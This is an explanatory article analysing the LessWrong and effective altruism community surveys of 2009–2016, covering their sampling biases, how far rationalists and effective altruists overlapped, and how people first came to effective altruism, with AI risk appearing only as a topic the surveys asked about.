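# What the LessWrong and effective altruism surveys of 2009–2016 show about shared membership and AI risk

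## The two communities and the surveys they ran

LessWrong is an internet forum about how to reason well. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. The two communities developed together from about 2009, shared many members, and both took seriously the idea that artificial intelligence could one day threaten human survival. Between 2009 and 2016, volunteers from within the communities surveyed LessWrong readers six times and effective altruists twice. The results are the main numerical record of how far the groups overlapped, where their members' money went and how much they worried about AI.

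### LessWrong

LessWrong opened in 2009 as an offshoot of Overcoming Bias, a blog where the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about the mistakes people make when judging evidence. Yudkowsky's long series of posts there, the Sequences, gave the new forum its vocabulary and many of its main interests, including probability theory, cognitive bias, quantum physics, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them) and the future of AI. Members of the community around the forum call themselves rationalists.

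A "rationalist" in these surveys is anyone who filled in the form and either read LessWrong or moved in its circles, so the label covers very different degrees of attachment. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, ran the first five LessWrong surveys. His *2011 Survey Results* (2011) reports that 302 of the 1,090 people who answered the second survey had been reading since the Overcoming Bias days. Another 196 had arrived through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction in which Yudkowsky teaches the same ideas. Only 253 said they had read almost all of the Sequences. His *2014 Survey Results* (2015) lists 528 of 1,503 respondents as lurkers, who read the forum without posting, and only 154 as regulars at its local meetups.

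Two charities close to the forum appear often in the answers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, studies how to keep a very capable AI from harming people. It was called the Singularity Institute until 2013 and appears as SIAI in the earlier surveys. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) runs workshops on reasoning skills. Alexander grouped the two in his donation questions, so the totals combine gifts for teaching rationality with gifts for AI research.

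### Effective altruism

Effective altruism grew out of several organisations that wanted charities to be judged more strictly by their results. GiveWell, which two former hedge fund analysts started in 2007, investigates charities and recommends a few. Its picks for 2013 were the Against Malaria Foundation, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (which treats parasitic worm infections) and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households. Giving What We Can, which began in Oxford in 2009, asks members to pledge a tenth of their income. It had 644 members by November 2014, many of them students on a 1% pledge, according to Hurford, Reese and colleagues in *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*. 80,000 Hours, which also began in Oxford, advises people on careers. It popularised earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate more.

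The movement always had concerns besides poverty. Hurford and colleagues took their list of its causes from a LessWrong post that named four: poverty, metacharity, the far future and animals. Metacharity is work that promotes or directs effective giving rather than delivering aid. The far-future cause includes existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and AI is one of them. That this list appeared on LessWrong is some evidence that the two groups were close.

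Measuring that closeness is useful for practical reasons. Organisers of effective altruism wanted to know where recruits came from, and a forum that supplied many of them would deserve attention. AI risk was an old theme on LessWrong and one cause among several for effective altruists. If a large part of the movement consisted of rationalists, its support for AI work might come from shared membership more than from arguments that had persuaded outsiders. Anyone comparing the two sets of surveys also needs to know how many people filled in both, since agreement between them is weak evidence if the respondents were the same people. Below, "dual identification" means counting as both a rationalist and an effective altruist.

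### The eight surveys

| Survey | Organiser | Opened | Results | Days open | Respondents | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong 2009 | Scott Alexander | 3 May 2009 | 12 May 2009 | 9 at most | 166 | LessWrong |
| LessWrong 2011 | Scott Alexander | 1 Nov 2011 | 5 Dec 2011 | 33 | 1,090 | LessWrong |
| LessWrong 2012 | Scott Alexander | 3 Nov 2012 | 7 Dec 2012 | 23 | 1,195 | LessWrong |
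| LessWrong 2013 | Scott Alexander | 22 Nov 2013 | 19 Jan 2014 | 40 | 1,636 | LessWrong |
| EA 2014 | .impact and Charity Science | 2 May 2014 | 17 Mar 2015 | 156, to the analysts' cut-off on 5 Oct | 1,146, of whom 813 effective altruists | Facebook groups, LessWrong, blogs, mailing lists, personal contact |
| LessWrong 2014 | Scott Alexander | 26 Oct 2014 | 5 Jan 2015 | 27 | 1,503 | LessWrong |
| EA 2015 | .impact | Nov 2015 | 29 July 2016 | end date not given | 2,904, of whom 2,352 effective altruists | EA Facebook group first, then LessWrong and the EA Forum |
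| LessWrong 2016 ("Diaspora") | "namespace" and "Elo" | 24 Mar 2016 | 14 May 2016 | 39 | 3,083 | LessWrong, EA Forum |

Most of the LessWrong dates come from *Surveys*, the forum's index of survey posts. For the first effective altruism survey, the opening date comes from *Timeline of effective altruism*, an online chronology, and the publication date is that of Peter Wildeford's forum post (2015). Wildeford was on the survey team under his earlier name, Peter Hurford.

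No LessWrong survey ran in 2010 or 2015. Alexander called the 2011 survey the second, and the index lists only a poll about Asperger's syndrome for 2010. Two later lists of turnouts omit both years. One is in a reader's comment, *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott's original survey*, and Screwtape (2024) compiled the other in *2023 Survey Results*. The commenter dated surveys by the month of their results, so the entry for January 2015 is the 2014 survey.

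The number of days a survey stayed open affected its total less than one might expect. In 2013, 1,506 of the 1,636 respondents answered within the first 23 days. When the 2014 total came in lower, Alexander pointed out that the survey had been open for 13 fewer days. About ten responses a day were arriving at the end, so 13 more days at that rate would have added 130 and brought the total to 1,633, nearly the same as in 2013.

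The 2016 survey's organisers counted 3,083 responses, more than double the 2014 figure, but the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* gives 2,565 respondents. Forms that people opened and then abandoned may account for some of the gap. In 2014, 1,490 of 1,503 respondents (99%) gave their sex as male or female; in 2016, only 2,414 of 3,083 (78%) did. Counting only people who answered that question, the increase from 2014 to 2016 was 62%, compared with 105% for all responses.

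### Who ran them, and why

Alexander ran the surveys as a hobby. He told readers in 2009 that he was not a statistician, and a fellow blogger, Ozy, did much of the analysis for the 2013 and 2014 editions. His results posts began with the number of respondents, then covered age, politics, religion, unusual beliefs and other topics readers had proposed that year. The questions on effective altruism and AI risk were among dozens of others, and the series was not designed to study either subject.

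By 2016 Alexander no longer ran the survey, though he had written most of the questions. One of the new organisers, who posts as namespace, explained in *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) that the new survey began as market research for a planned website, FortForecast. An acquaintance who was working on a successor to LessWrong suggested turning it into that year's LessWrong survey, so many of its questions concern what had gone wrong with the old site and what people wanted from a new one. By then much of the readership had scattered to other blogs and forums, and "Diaspora" in the title refers to them. The organisers also looked for respondents beyond LessWrong. A notice went up on the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site, on 3 April, after Elo's call for answers, *Lesswrong 2016 Survey* (2016).

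Effective altruists had less data about their community before 2014. Joey Savoie and Xio Kikauka of Charity Science, a fundraising group, had interviewed 42 members, many of them very active, and 80,000 Hours had surveyed the users of its careers advice. Charity Science and .impact, a network of volunteers, ran the first survey of the wider movement. Its announcement, *2014 survey of effective altruists* (2014), invited people to answer around 40 questions, mostly multiple choice, and offered $250 to one participant. The organisers also planned uses for the answers beyond statistics, including a map of effective altruists with contact details and a public register of donations. Tom Ash collected the data and Hurford led the analysis separately, so that the person collecting responses could not influence them after seeing early results.

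### When each question arrived

The survey forms included AI from early on, and effective altruism only later. In 2009 Alexander asked LessWrong readers how likely humanity was to reach 2100 without a catastrophe that killed more than 90% of people. The surveys used this definition of a global catastrophe, which differs from an existential risk because the survivors might recover. A reader's remark about the released data suggests that he also asked that year which risk was the most serious, but the first published counts date from 2011. One of the options was "unfriendly AI", the community's term for a very capable AI whose goals conflict with human survival or welfare.

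By 2012 the LessWrong survey included questions about donations to SIAI and CFAR, but Alexander did not ask readers whether they were effective altruists until 2013. In 2014 he asked separately whether they identified with the movement and whether they took part in its community. He also had them rate MIRI's mission and its effectiveness, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The LessWrong surveys therefore provide no data on who identified with both communities before 2013, when the forum was already four years old.

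Respondents to the 2014 effective altruism survey could select as many causes as they supported, and AI was a separate option. The 2015 results instead show which cause respondents called their top priority. Both surveys asked whether people had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong.

### From 2,408 visitors to 813 effective altruists

Three different totals circulate for the 2014 effective altruism survey. The largest, 2,408, is the number of separate visitors who loaded the survey page. Hurford and colleagues loosely say in their summary that 2,408 people took the survey, but they explain in a footnote that opening and closing the page created a blank form. Some people who left blank forms may have seen that the survey was not meant for them, while others may have been effective altruists who didn't want to fill it in. There is no way to distinguish the two groups from the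 blank forms.

Of the 2,408 people, 1,146 (47.6%) answered the question "Could you, however loosely, be described as an EA?" Among them, 813 (70.9%) said yes and 333 said no. The analysts based the rest of their findings on the 813, excluding from each question those who skipped it. The definition was broad enough that someone who had read a few articles and liked the idea could truthfully say yes, and 11 people said yes even though they also said they had never heard the term "effective altruism".

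That last figure comes from a table crossing the two answers. The accompanying text gives 12 such people instead of 11. A footnote gives the number missing from the table as 1,106, but the table's four cells add up to 1,135 (795 + 11 + 171 + 158), which would leave 1,273 of the 2,408 missing. Neither discrepancy affects the 813.

Hurford and colleagues quote an estimate by Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours that there were between one and two thousand effective altruists in the world. If he was right, the 813 in the survey were between 41% and 81% of the total. *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* (Cundy 2016) reports 2,904 sincere respondents, of whom 2,352 (81%) considered themselves effective altruists. That is 2.9 times as many as in the previous survey, which suggests that Todd's estimate was low or that the movement grew very fast. The previous survey's figure of 2,408 counts page loads,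 so it is not comparable with the 2,904 respondents.

### What kind of samples these are

Suppose a librarian wants to know what the people of a town read, and leaves questionnaires on the library's front desk. This is a convenience sample, because the forms go to whoever is easy to reach, and nobody knows how likely any given resident was to get one. The keenest readers are the most likely of the visitors who see the forms to fill one in. This is self-selection, which means that respondents decide for themselves whether to take part. If library users make up a fifth of the town but fill in nine tenths of the completed forms, the librarian has oversampled them and will overestimate how much the town reads. Leaving more forms on the same desk would not correct the overestimate.

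There was no register of rationalists or effective altruists from which to draw a random sample, so the organisers of all eight surveys posted a link where they expected to find people and relied on them to volunteer. They posted the LessWrong surveys up to 2014 on LessWrong itself, which favoured people who visited often and had patience for a long form. In 2012 Alexander found that many of his acquaintances with close ties to the community had not known a survey was running until he told them.

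The 2014 effective altruism survey recruited from more places, but unevenly. Its link went out through LessWrong, Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex and mailing lists including those of MIRI and CFAR's former students. It did not appear on the websites of GiveWell, Giving What We Can or 80,000 Hours. Hurford and colleagues accepted that this might have oversampled LessWrong readers. Gregory Lewis, commenting on the forum version of *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, thought the data too unreliable to interpret in most cases. For the 2015 survey, the team first released the link only in the effective altruism Facebook group, with strict instructions not to share it. Cundy explains that this gave them one batch of answers whose source they could be fairly sure of, which they could compare with all later answers.

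## Rationalists who called themselves effective altruists

About a third of the LessWrong readers who answered the question in 2013 and 2014 called themselves effective altruists. In 2014, about one in six said they took part in the effective altruism community. These are the earliest direct counts of people who identified with both groups. Estimates of the overlap depend on what respondents meant by yes and which total is used as the denominator.

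### Label, participation and conduct

The surveys touch on three ways of being an effective altruist. People can accept the label, which only means answering yes on a form. They can take part in the community, for instance by going to meetups or joining online discussions. Or they can act on the ideas, by giving to charities GiveWell recommends or choosing a career for the good it will do.

A person can act on effective altruist ideas, belong to the community or call themselves an effective altruist without doing the other two. A programmer who reads GiveWell's reports and donates every December, but knows no other effective altruists and dislikes the name, does only the first. A student who has no money to give but argues about charities online every night might do only the other two. Dual identification, as it can be counted from the surveys, refers to what people called themselves.

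The "rationalist" label is based on even less evidence than the "effective altruist" one, since anyone who filled in the LessWrong survey counted as a rationalist. In 2013 that included 584 people (36% of the total) who read the forum but had no account.

### The counts

In 2013, 468 people said they were effective altruists, 883 said they were not and 286 left the question blank. (These add up to 1,637, one more than the number of respondents.) The 2016 organisers kept both of Alexander's 2014 questions, one about the label and one about participation.

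| Survey | Question | Yes | No | Blank | Yes, as a share of all respondents | Yes, as a share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong 2013 | Effective altruist? | 468 | 883 | 286 | 28.6% | 34.6% |
| LessWrong 2014 | Self-identify? | 422 | 758 | 323 | 28.1% | 35.8% |
| LessWrong 2014 | Take part in the community? | 191 | 987 | 325 | 12.7% | 16.2% |
| LessWrong 2016 | Self-identify? | 665 | 1,030 | 1,388 | 21.6% | 39.2% |
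| LessWrong 2016 | Take part in the community? | 314 | 1,390 | 1,379 | 10.2% | 18.4% |

The blanks for 2014 and 2016 are the total number of respondents minus the yes and no answers.

Alexander remarked in *2014 Survey Results* that the numbers had hardly changed since the year before, despite the movement's outreach. That seems right. The number of people accepting the label fell by 10%, while the number of respondents fell by 8%. Effective altruists fell by half a percentage point as a share of everyone who took the survey, but rose by 1.1 points as a share of those who answered the question. The directions differ because more people left the question blank in 2014 (21.5%, up from 17.5%). Even in random samples of this size, chance alone would often produce a difference of about a point.

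In 2014, 422 respondents identified as effective altruists, but only 191 said they took part. At least 231 of the identifiers, or 55%, therefore did not say they took part. The number is higher if some participants did not accept the label, but we can't tell from the published totals because Alexander did not cross-tabulate the two questions.

### Dividing by everyone or by those who answered

The percentages in Alexander's results posts are easy to misread because they are shares of all respondents, including those who skipped the question. In 2013, 28.6% called themselves effective altruists. One LessWrong commenter asked whether the other 71.4% wanted altruism to be ineffective or considered it a bad idea altogether, if effective altruism only meant that altruism should be effective. The 71.4% combines the 53.9% who said no and the 17.5% who did not answer, but the question still applies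 to the 883 people who said no. The commenter's own explanation was that the movement carried a good deal of baggage beyond the slogan, which people were rejecting.

Dividing by all respondents counts every blank as a no, while dividing by those who answered assumes that people who skipped the question would have split the same way. In 2013, the share of respondents who were effective altruists could have been anywhere from 28.6%, if none of those who skipped the question were, to 46.1%, if all of them were.

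Most of the 286 people who skipped this question had probably grown tired of a long form and were not avoiding the effective altruist label, since skipping was common for miscellaneous questions. In 2013, 277 people left blank a question about starting a business and 215 left blank one about whether they had taken earlier surveys, while only 21 failed to give their sex. The share among those who answered, 34.6%, is therefore probably the better estimate. It may be a little high, because readers who give up on a LessWrong survey are probably less attached to the forum and to the causes popular there.

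Hurford and colleagues give a third version of the 2013 figure. They cite the 468 in their main text, but in an appendix comparing the two surveys they count 432 effective altruists, or 35% of those who answered. They probably used the public data file, which left out anyone who wanted their answers kept private. About 1,480 of the 1,636 respondents, or 90%, had agreed to publication, and 432 is 92% of 468. The share of effective altruists is nearly the same in both counts, so the people who kept their answers private do not seem to have differed much on this question.

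### Who accepted the label and who refused it

A reader commenting on the 2013 results wrote that they had been unsure whether to call themselves an effective altruist. They agreed with the movement's philosophy but decided against the label because they had just been reminded that they had given nothing to charity in the past year. If the survey's own question about donations reminded them, the survey influenced their answer.

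The reader raised this as a possible bias in Alexander's finding that effective altruists gave more than other respondents, and it is a good objection. If people who have given nothing tend not to call themselves effective altruists, the group will look generous partly because it leaves out non-donors. *LWer Effective Altruism donations, 2013–2014*, a reanalysis of two years of LessWrong data, found that the label still predicted larger gifts after controlling for age and income. Those controls do not remove the possible bias, because the reader's decision had nothing to do with age or income.

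People could call themselves effective altruists without any contact with the movement. In the 2014 effective altruism survey, 11 or 12 respondents accepted the label although they had never heard the term, so they must have judged from the words alone or from whatever the survey page told them. They were about 1.4% of the self-described effective altruists who answered both questions, too few to affect the total.

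Calling oneself an effective altruist did not require giving money either. Of the 588 self-described effective altruists in that survey who reported their donations for 2013, 127 (22%) had given nothing. They accepted the label even though the LessWrong reader had declined it because of a year without donations. A reader of the forum version of Hurford and colleagues asked why so many people identified with the movement without donating. Someone replied that their average age was around 25 and that many were students or just starting work.

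The phrase "however loosely" in the effective altruism survey's question probably also affected the answers. Of the people in that survey who had heard the term and answered both questions, only 17.7% said no. On LessWrong in 2014, where the question was about self-identification, 64% of those who answered said no. Most of this gap must exist because effective altruists are more likely to open a survey about effective altruism. No organiser tried both wordings on the same people, so it is impossible to say how much of the rest is due to the phrase.

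Later organisers of the effective altruism survey tried to separate agreement from identity. For *EA Survey Series 2018*, Lauren Whetstone compared people who accepted the label with people who broadly subscribed to the movement's basic ideas but did not accept it. A third of the first group had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, compared with 5% of the second. The label was still not a reliable guide to an individual's commitment. One reader responded that being asked to identify as an effective altruist was like being asked to identify as a good person, and that no amount of giving would make saying yes feel less presumptuous.

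Alexander also looked for a sign of altruism that did not involve money. Using 1,255 clear answers from 2013, he found that 51% of effective altruists had given blood, compared with 47% of other respondents, a difference that was not statistically significant. One commenter replied that they had given blood before becoming an effective altruist and had stopped because they did not think it was effective. A survey that counted good deeds would have recorded this change as a loss of altruism, so the similar donation rates do not necessarily show that the label had little to do with conduct.

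### The 2016 survey

In the 2016 survey, 665 people identified as effective altruists, or 39.23% of those who answered the question. The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* reports this as an 11.13% increase in membership since 2014. That figure is 39.23 minus 28.1, which compares the share of those who answered in 2016 with the share of all respondents in 2014. The organiser who wrote the analysis, namespace, had noticed that the 2014 percentages did not add up to 100 and warned that the comparison was uncertain. They fell short because the 2014 total included people who left the question blank. Among those who answered in each year, identification rose by 3.5 percentage points, from 35.76% to 39.23%. The same correction reduces the reported rise in participation from 5.7 points to 2.2.

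Dividing both years by all respondents would turn the increase into a fall, from 28.1% to 21.6%, but that comparison is worse because it counts people who never reached the question about identity or skipped the whole topic. They account for nearly all of the 1,388 blanks, since 1,750 people answered a question about whether they knew what effective altruism was and 1,695 answered the one about identity. The rise of 3.5 points is small, and the organisers' notice on the EA Forum could account for some or all of it.

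The 2016 survey shows that many people approved of effective altruism without identifying with it. Of the 1,701 people who gave an opinion of the movement, 1,344 (79%) were positive or mostly positive. Only 665 people accepted the label, so at least 679 of those who approved did not call themselves effective altruists. Unfamiliarity cannot explain much of this gap, because 89% of those asked said they knew what effective altruism was.

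The organisers asked respondents whether they had ever felt moral anxiety over effective altruism, and namespace later split the answers by whether respondents identified as effective altruists, to compare donations. In that subset, 249 of 563 effective altruists (44%) said they had, as did 244 of 923 other respondents (26%).

When asked whether effective altruism had caused them to make donations they otherwise would not have made, 666 respondents said yes and 1,030 said no. This split is almost identical to the one for identifying as an effective altruist, but the totals do not establish that the same people gave both answers. Some of the 666 may have been donors who did not call themselves effective altruists, offset by people who did but had not yet donated because of the movement.

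The analysis also gives the number of effective altruists in each of the communities that readers had scattered to. These groups overlap because many respondents belonged to several.

| Community | Effective altruists | Members in the sample | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Hub | 86 | 99 | 86.9% |
| Rationalist Facebook | 89 | 151 | 58.9% |
| LessWrong meetups | 109 | 216 | 50.5% |
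| Rationalist Tumblr | 175 | 352 | 49.7% |
| Slate Star Codex | 343 | 837 | 41.0% |
| LessWrong | 136 | 354 | 38.4% |
| Hacker News | 91 | 253 | 36.0% |
| The #lesswrong chat channel | 19 | 77 | 24.7% |

Half of the people who came to meetups called themselves effective altruists, compared with fewer than two in five on the forum itself. The share was lower still in the chat channel, though that group had only 77 people. Rationalists who met in person or on Facebook may have been more likely to become effective altruists, or effective altruists may have been more eager to meet people. The measured overlap depends on which rationalists a survey reaches, and one that reached mainly the sociable ones would put it at around half. Even on the Effective Altruism Hub, a website that hosted profiles of the movement's members, 13 of 99 users did not call themselves effective altruists.

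### The Slate Star Codex reader survey

Alexander once asked his blog's readers about both identities. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey* (2014) asks whether respondents identify as "a Less Wronger or 'aspiring rationalist'" and, in a separate question, whether they identify as effective altruists. The same page has similar questions about transhumanism, feminism and social justice, and neoreaction, a far-right political movement that had a following online. Respondents would count as both rationalists and effective altruists only if they had claimed both labels, whereas the LessWrong surveys presume the first.

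The evidence places Alexander's survey in November 2014, when that year's LessWrong survey was still open or had just closed. He labeled the form the 2014 survey and told readers that anyone who had followed the blog since it began, in February 2013, had been there for 21 months.

Alexander released the survey answers as a public data file, but no one seems to have published a tally of the two identity questions. His write-up, Slate Star Codex's *2D:4D Ratio And Psychological Traits* (2015), is about whether the relative length of people's fingers predicts their masculinity or their views on feminism. It reports that 122 people supplied a plausible finger measurement, compared with 407 in the LessWrong survey. If the blog's readers were about as willing as LessWrong's to provide one, roughly 400 to 500 people took the blog's survey.

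Counting the people in that file who call themselves both rationalists and effective altruists would understate the overlap among readers of Alexander's blog. He told readers to skip the form if they had already taken the LessWrong survey and reported in it that they read his blog, and those are the readers most likely to call themselves rationalists. A fuller count would have to include the blog's readers from the LessWrong data. Alexander merged the two files for his finger study, but he described the result as haphazard and advised against relying on it.

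### The overlap seen from each side

Even if a third of rationalists are effective altruists, the share of effective altruists who are rationalists may not be a third. Each share is the number of people in both groups divided by the size of one group, so the shares differ when the groups differ in size. For example, if 10 members of a 20-person choir also belong to a tennis club with 200 members, they make up half of the choir but 5% of the club.

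In the 2013 survey, 468 rationalists called themselves effective altruists, and in 2014, 422 did. A reasonable estimate of their number is 450, roughly midway between the two counts. Adding the counts together would be a mistake, because half of the 2014 respondents said they had taken an earlier survey, so many people must be in both. About 1,350 people answered the question in 2013, so 450 is about a third of the rationalists who gave an answer.

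The total number of effective altruists has to come from outside the LessWrong surveys. Todd estimated that there were 1,000 to 2,000, which Hurford and colleagues say he based on the 80,000 Hours survey. The 450 rationalists among them would have made up 45% of the movement at the low estimate and 22.5% at the high one. With the same LessWrong answers, the share of effective altruists who were rationalists could therefore have been well above or well below the share of rationalists who were effective altruists.

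This calculation assumes that the LessWrong survey reached every rationalist who was also an effective altruist, which it certainly did not. Suppose it reached half of them, and half of all other rationalists too. The share of rationalists who were effective altruists would still be a third, because 900 out of 2,700 is the same fraction as 450 out of 1,350. But the 900 would be 45% of a movement of 2,000, or 90% of a movement of 1,000. A share of 90% is hard to believe for a movement with strong roots in Oxford and GiveWell. Either the survey missed fewer than half of the rationalists who were effective altruists, or the movement was larger than Todd's lower figure.

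The 2015 survey included 2,352 effective altruists. If the movement was already that large in 2014, the 450 would have been 19% of it.

The calculation also assumes that Todd and the LessWrong respondents meant the same thing by "effective altruist". Todd may not have been trying to count readers who ticked yes on a long form because the idea seemed sensible. If he meant active members, it is better to compare his estimate with the 191 LessWrong readers who said they took part in the community. They would have made up between 10% and 19% of the movement, less than half the share found by counting everyone who accepted the label.

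## Effective altruists who came through LessWrong

In the 2014 effective altruism survey, 255 of the 813 effective altruists said they had first heard of the movement on LessWrong. That is more than twice as many as first heard of it from a friend, the next most common answer. The number who identified with both communities could be higher or lower than 255, because that figure may include people who read one LessWrong post and never came back, and may leave out longtime rationalists who first heard about effective altruism elsewhere, such as from a colleague.

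### First contact in 2014

Hurford and colleagues report two questions about how people came to effective altruism. Respondents could give only one answer when asked where they had first heard of it, but could name as many groups as they liked when asked what had helped them get more involved.

| Source | First heard there (one answer) | Share of 813 | Helped them get more involved (any number of answers) |
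|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 255 | 31.4% | 316 |
| Friend | 119 | 14.6% | 196 (friends and family) |
| Personal contact | – | – | 237 |
| Giving What We Can | 82 | 10.1% | 180 |
| 80,000 Hours | 41 | 5.0% | 150 |
| GiveWell | 39 | 4.8% | 267 |
| Peter Singer's TED talk | 37 | 4.6% | in the row for The Life You Can Save |
| Facebook | 35 | 4.3% | 144 (with blogs and other online groups) |
| The Life You Can Save | 32 | 3.9% | 113 (with all mentions of Singer) |
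| Local group | – | – | 97 |
| Internet search | 10 | 1.2% | – |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | 3 | 0.4% | – |
| Other | 92 | 11.3% | – |
| No answer | 68 | 8.4% | 43 |

Peter Singer is a philosopher who has argued since the 1970s that people in rich countries should give much more to the poor. He founded the charity The Life You Can Save.

The published table gives Giving What We Can's share as 11.32%, but 82 out of 813 is 10.1%. The count is probably right and the percentage wrong, because the counts in the first column add up to 813. The 92 "other" answers do make 11.32%, so someone may have copied that figure into the wrong row. The total also supports the table's count of 119 people who first heard of effective altruism from friends. *A taxonomy of EA origin stories*, which uses the survey to describe how people join the movement, gives 126, which would bring the total to 820.

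Leaving out the 68 people who gave no answer raises LessWrong's share to 34.2%. The write-in answers barely change that share. Nine people named Swiss effective altruism groups, nine named the Centre for Effective Altruism, and only three named CFAR, the charity on that list closest to LessWrong.

In a discussion of the survey by Hurford and colleagues, Gregory Lewis objected that results like these were predictable, because the survey's uneven publicity would tilt the answers towards the ways LessWrong readers get involved. Another reader replied that the counts were still useful as minimums, and Lewis agreed, though he did not find most of the minimums surprising. If respondents remembered correctly, at least 255 effective altruists first heard of the movement on LessWrong. They would make up at least about 13% of a movement of 2,000 people, which is Todd's upper estimate.

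### From hearing to involvement

LessWrong's lead over GiveWell was much smaller on the second question, about involvement. For every person who first heard of effective altruism from GiveWell, 6.5 first heard of it on LessWrong, but for involvement the ratio was only 1.2 to 1. The two columns can't be compared to show that GiveWell was far better than LessWrong at turning curious people into committed ones.

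Someone who reads about effective altruism on LessWrong, spends a month with GiveWell's reports and then joins a local group adds one only to LessWrong's count on the first question, but can add one each to the counts for LessWrong, GiveWell and local groups on the second. The 770 people who answered the second question gave 1,700 answers, or about 2.2 each, so most sources would have higher counts on that question even if they had done equally well at both stages. *Effective altruism survey results*, an independent reworking of the raw data, includes a charting tool that shows the difference. Plotting a single-answer question against itself gives one bar per group, while a question that allowed several answers gives more.

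The categories also changed between the questions. Singer's talk and his charity have separate rows in the first-contact results, with 69 people in total, but are combined in one row in the involvement results. "Friend" became two overlapping options, "friends and family" and "personal contact". *A taxonomy of EA origin stories* adds that some people made friends through a local group and probably ticked only the group, so the counts for friendship are too low.

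GiveWell helped 267 people get more involved, but only 39 said they had first heard of the movement there. Even if all 68 people who didn't say where they first heard of it had also started with GiveWell, at least 160 of the 267 must have heard of effective altruism somewhere else first. GiveWell therefore seems to have mostly helped people who already knew about the movement. LessWrong's figures give no such minimum, because the gap between 316 and 255 is only 61, and the 68 missing answers could account for all of it.

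Written comments in another survey are consistent with this. 80,000 Hours (2014) asked users of its careers advice how they had started engaging with the effective altruism community. People who had discovered it through LessWrong or Singer's talk often said they became fully involved only after following a link to 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can or GiveWell. A forum where people discuss charities can easily introduce them to the community, but an organisation with detailed research has more to offer someone who wants to act.

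### Samples recruited elsewhere

If LessWrong's lead came only from advertising the survey on LessWrong, it should disappear in samples that organisers recruited by other means. 80,000 Hours recruited one such sample in January 2014, when it promoted its survey through social media, its blog, its newsletter and emails to members. It received 206 responses in a month, 165 of them from people who considered themselves active supporters of effective altruism.

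Of those 165 people, 34 had discovered the movement through 80,000 Hours itself. Next on its list of important first contacts are Giving What We Can, then a single category for LessWrong, CFAR and MIRI (of which LessWrong was the most important), then word of mouth and Singer's talk. Hurford and colleagues summarise the same survey differently, with the Centre for Effective Altruism first and LessWrong second. They probably merged 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, since the Centre was the parent organisation of both. They seem to have done the same with their own data, where they rank the Centre second and word of mouth third. The two organisations' counts, 82 and 41, add up to 123, just above the 119 for friends.

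80,000 Hours expected its survey to over-represent itself and Giving What We Can, with which it worked closely, so their places at the top are no surprise. LessWrong's place just behind them is more informative because 80,000 Hours does not list the forum among the places where it advertised. Hurford and colleagues thought this made it less likely that their own high figure for LessWrong was due to oversampling.

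The 80,000 Hours survey supports the claim that LessWrong was a major route into effective altruism, but not the figure of 31.4%. If 80,000 Hours listed its sources in order of size, LessWrong, CFAR and MIRI together brought in no more than 34 of the 165 supporters, or 21%. The two surveys probably err in opposite directions, so LessWrong's true share may well lie between the two figures. But the samples are not fully independent. The LessWrong community was among the groups that had sent 80,000 Hours the most users, and some people may have answered both surveys, which opened only four months apart.

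Moderators of the effective altruism Facebook group messaged nearly everyone who joined in the month to 22 July 2015, asking where they had first heard of effective altruism. Of about 371 people, 216 replied. *EA Facebook New Member Report* (Larks, 2015) reports that 28% named a friend, 12% named Singer, 12% gave an answer connected with LessWrong and only 1% named Giving What We Can. The LessWrong category was broad, covering Yudkowsky, his Harry Potter story, Slate Star Codex, CFAR and MIRI.

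Larks concluded that LessWrong's strong result in the 2014 survey was not due only to disproportionate sampling. That conclusion is fair, but 12% for such a broad category is well under half of 31.4%. David Moss, who had worked on the analysis of the 2014 survey, compared the new answers with those from a random sample of the group's members taken in 2014. After adjusting for differences in the categories, he put LessWrong at about 20% in the earlier sample and about 10% in Larks's. Giving What We Can had fallen from 14% to less than 1%. Moss thought the most likely reason was that the random sample included people who had been involved for years, whereas the moderators had asked only newcomers. That difference could also explain the LessWrong gap. However, the random sample had only 28 people, so 20% is about six people.

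GiveWell's records seem to contradict these findings. GiveWell asked people who gave to its recommended charities in 2013 how they had found it, and 2,649 of 8,405 donors answered. Of those, 610 (23%) named Singer, the most common answer, while 280 named the *New York Times* and only 78 (3%) named LessWrong. Singer was also the most common source among donors who gave more than $2,000, accounting for 84 of the 397 whose source GiveWell knew. GiveWell's table for this group does not list LessWrong separately. GiveWell again found Singer and personal referrals to be the most common sources among its larger donors in 2014.

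The size of people's gifts does not explain the difference. When Hurford and colleagues looked only at respondents who had given at least $2,000, LessWrong was still the most common first contact. The more likely explanation is that GiveWell asked a different group of people a different question. It asked donors how they had found GiveWell, and many of them would not have called themselves effective altruists, so they would have had no reason to take a survey about effective altruism.

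GiveWell's figures are more useful for comparing LessWrong with Giving What We Can, since both were communities of people interested in effective giving. Among the donors who answered, about twice as many came to GiveWell through LessWrong as through Giving What We Can (78 against 38). The ratio was about three to one in the 2014 effective altruism survey and higher among the new Facebook members. Giving What We Can was ahead only in the 80,000 Hours survey, as one would expect from its sample.

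These surveys had different biases, so their shared finding that LessWrong was an important source of effective altruists is fairly convincing. Their estimates of its share differ, and only the 2014 survey's is near a third.

### First contact in 2015

LessWrong was again the most common first contact in *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, named by 20% of the 2,352 effective altruists. Personal connections accounted for 11%, and so did books, articles and blog posts. Another 20% did not answer. The number who came through LessWrong rose from 255 to about 470, but their share of those who answered the question fell from 34.2% to about 25%.

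Some of that fall may come from changes in the survey's answer categories. The published results for 2014 have no category for books, articles and blog posts, so people who had found the idea that way must have picked an organisation or "other". In 2015, someone who first found it in a LessWrong blog post could reasonably have chosen either LessWrong or the new category. "Personal connection" is also wider than "friend", since it can include relatives and colleagues.

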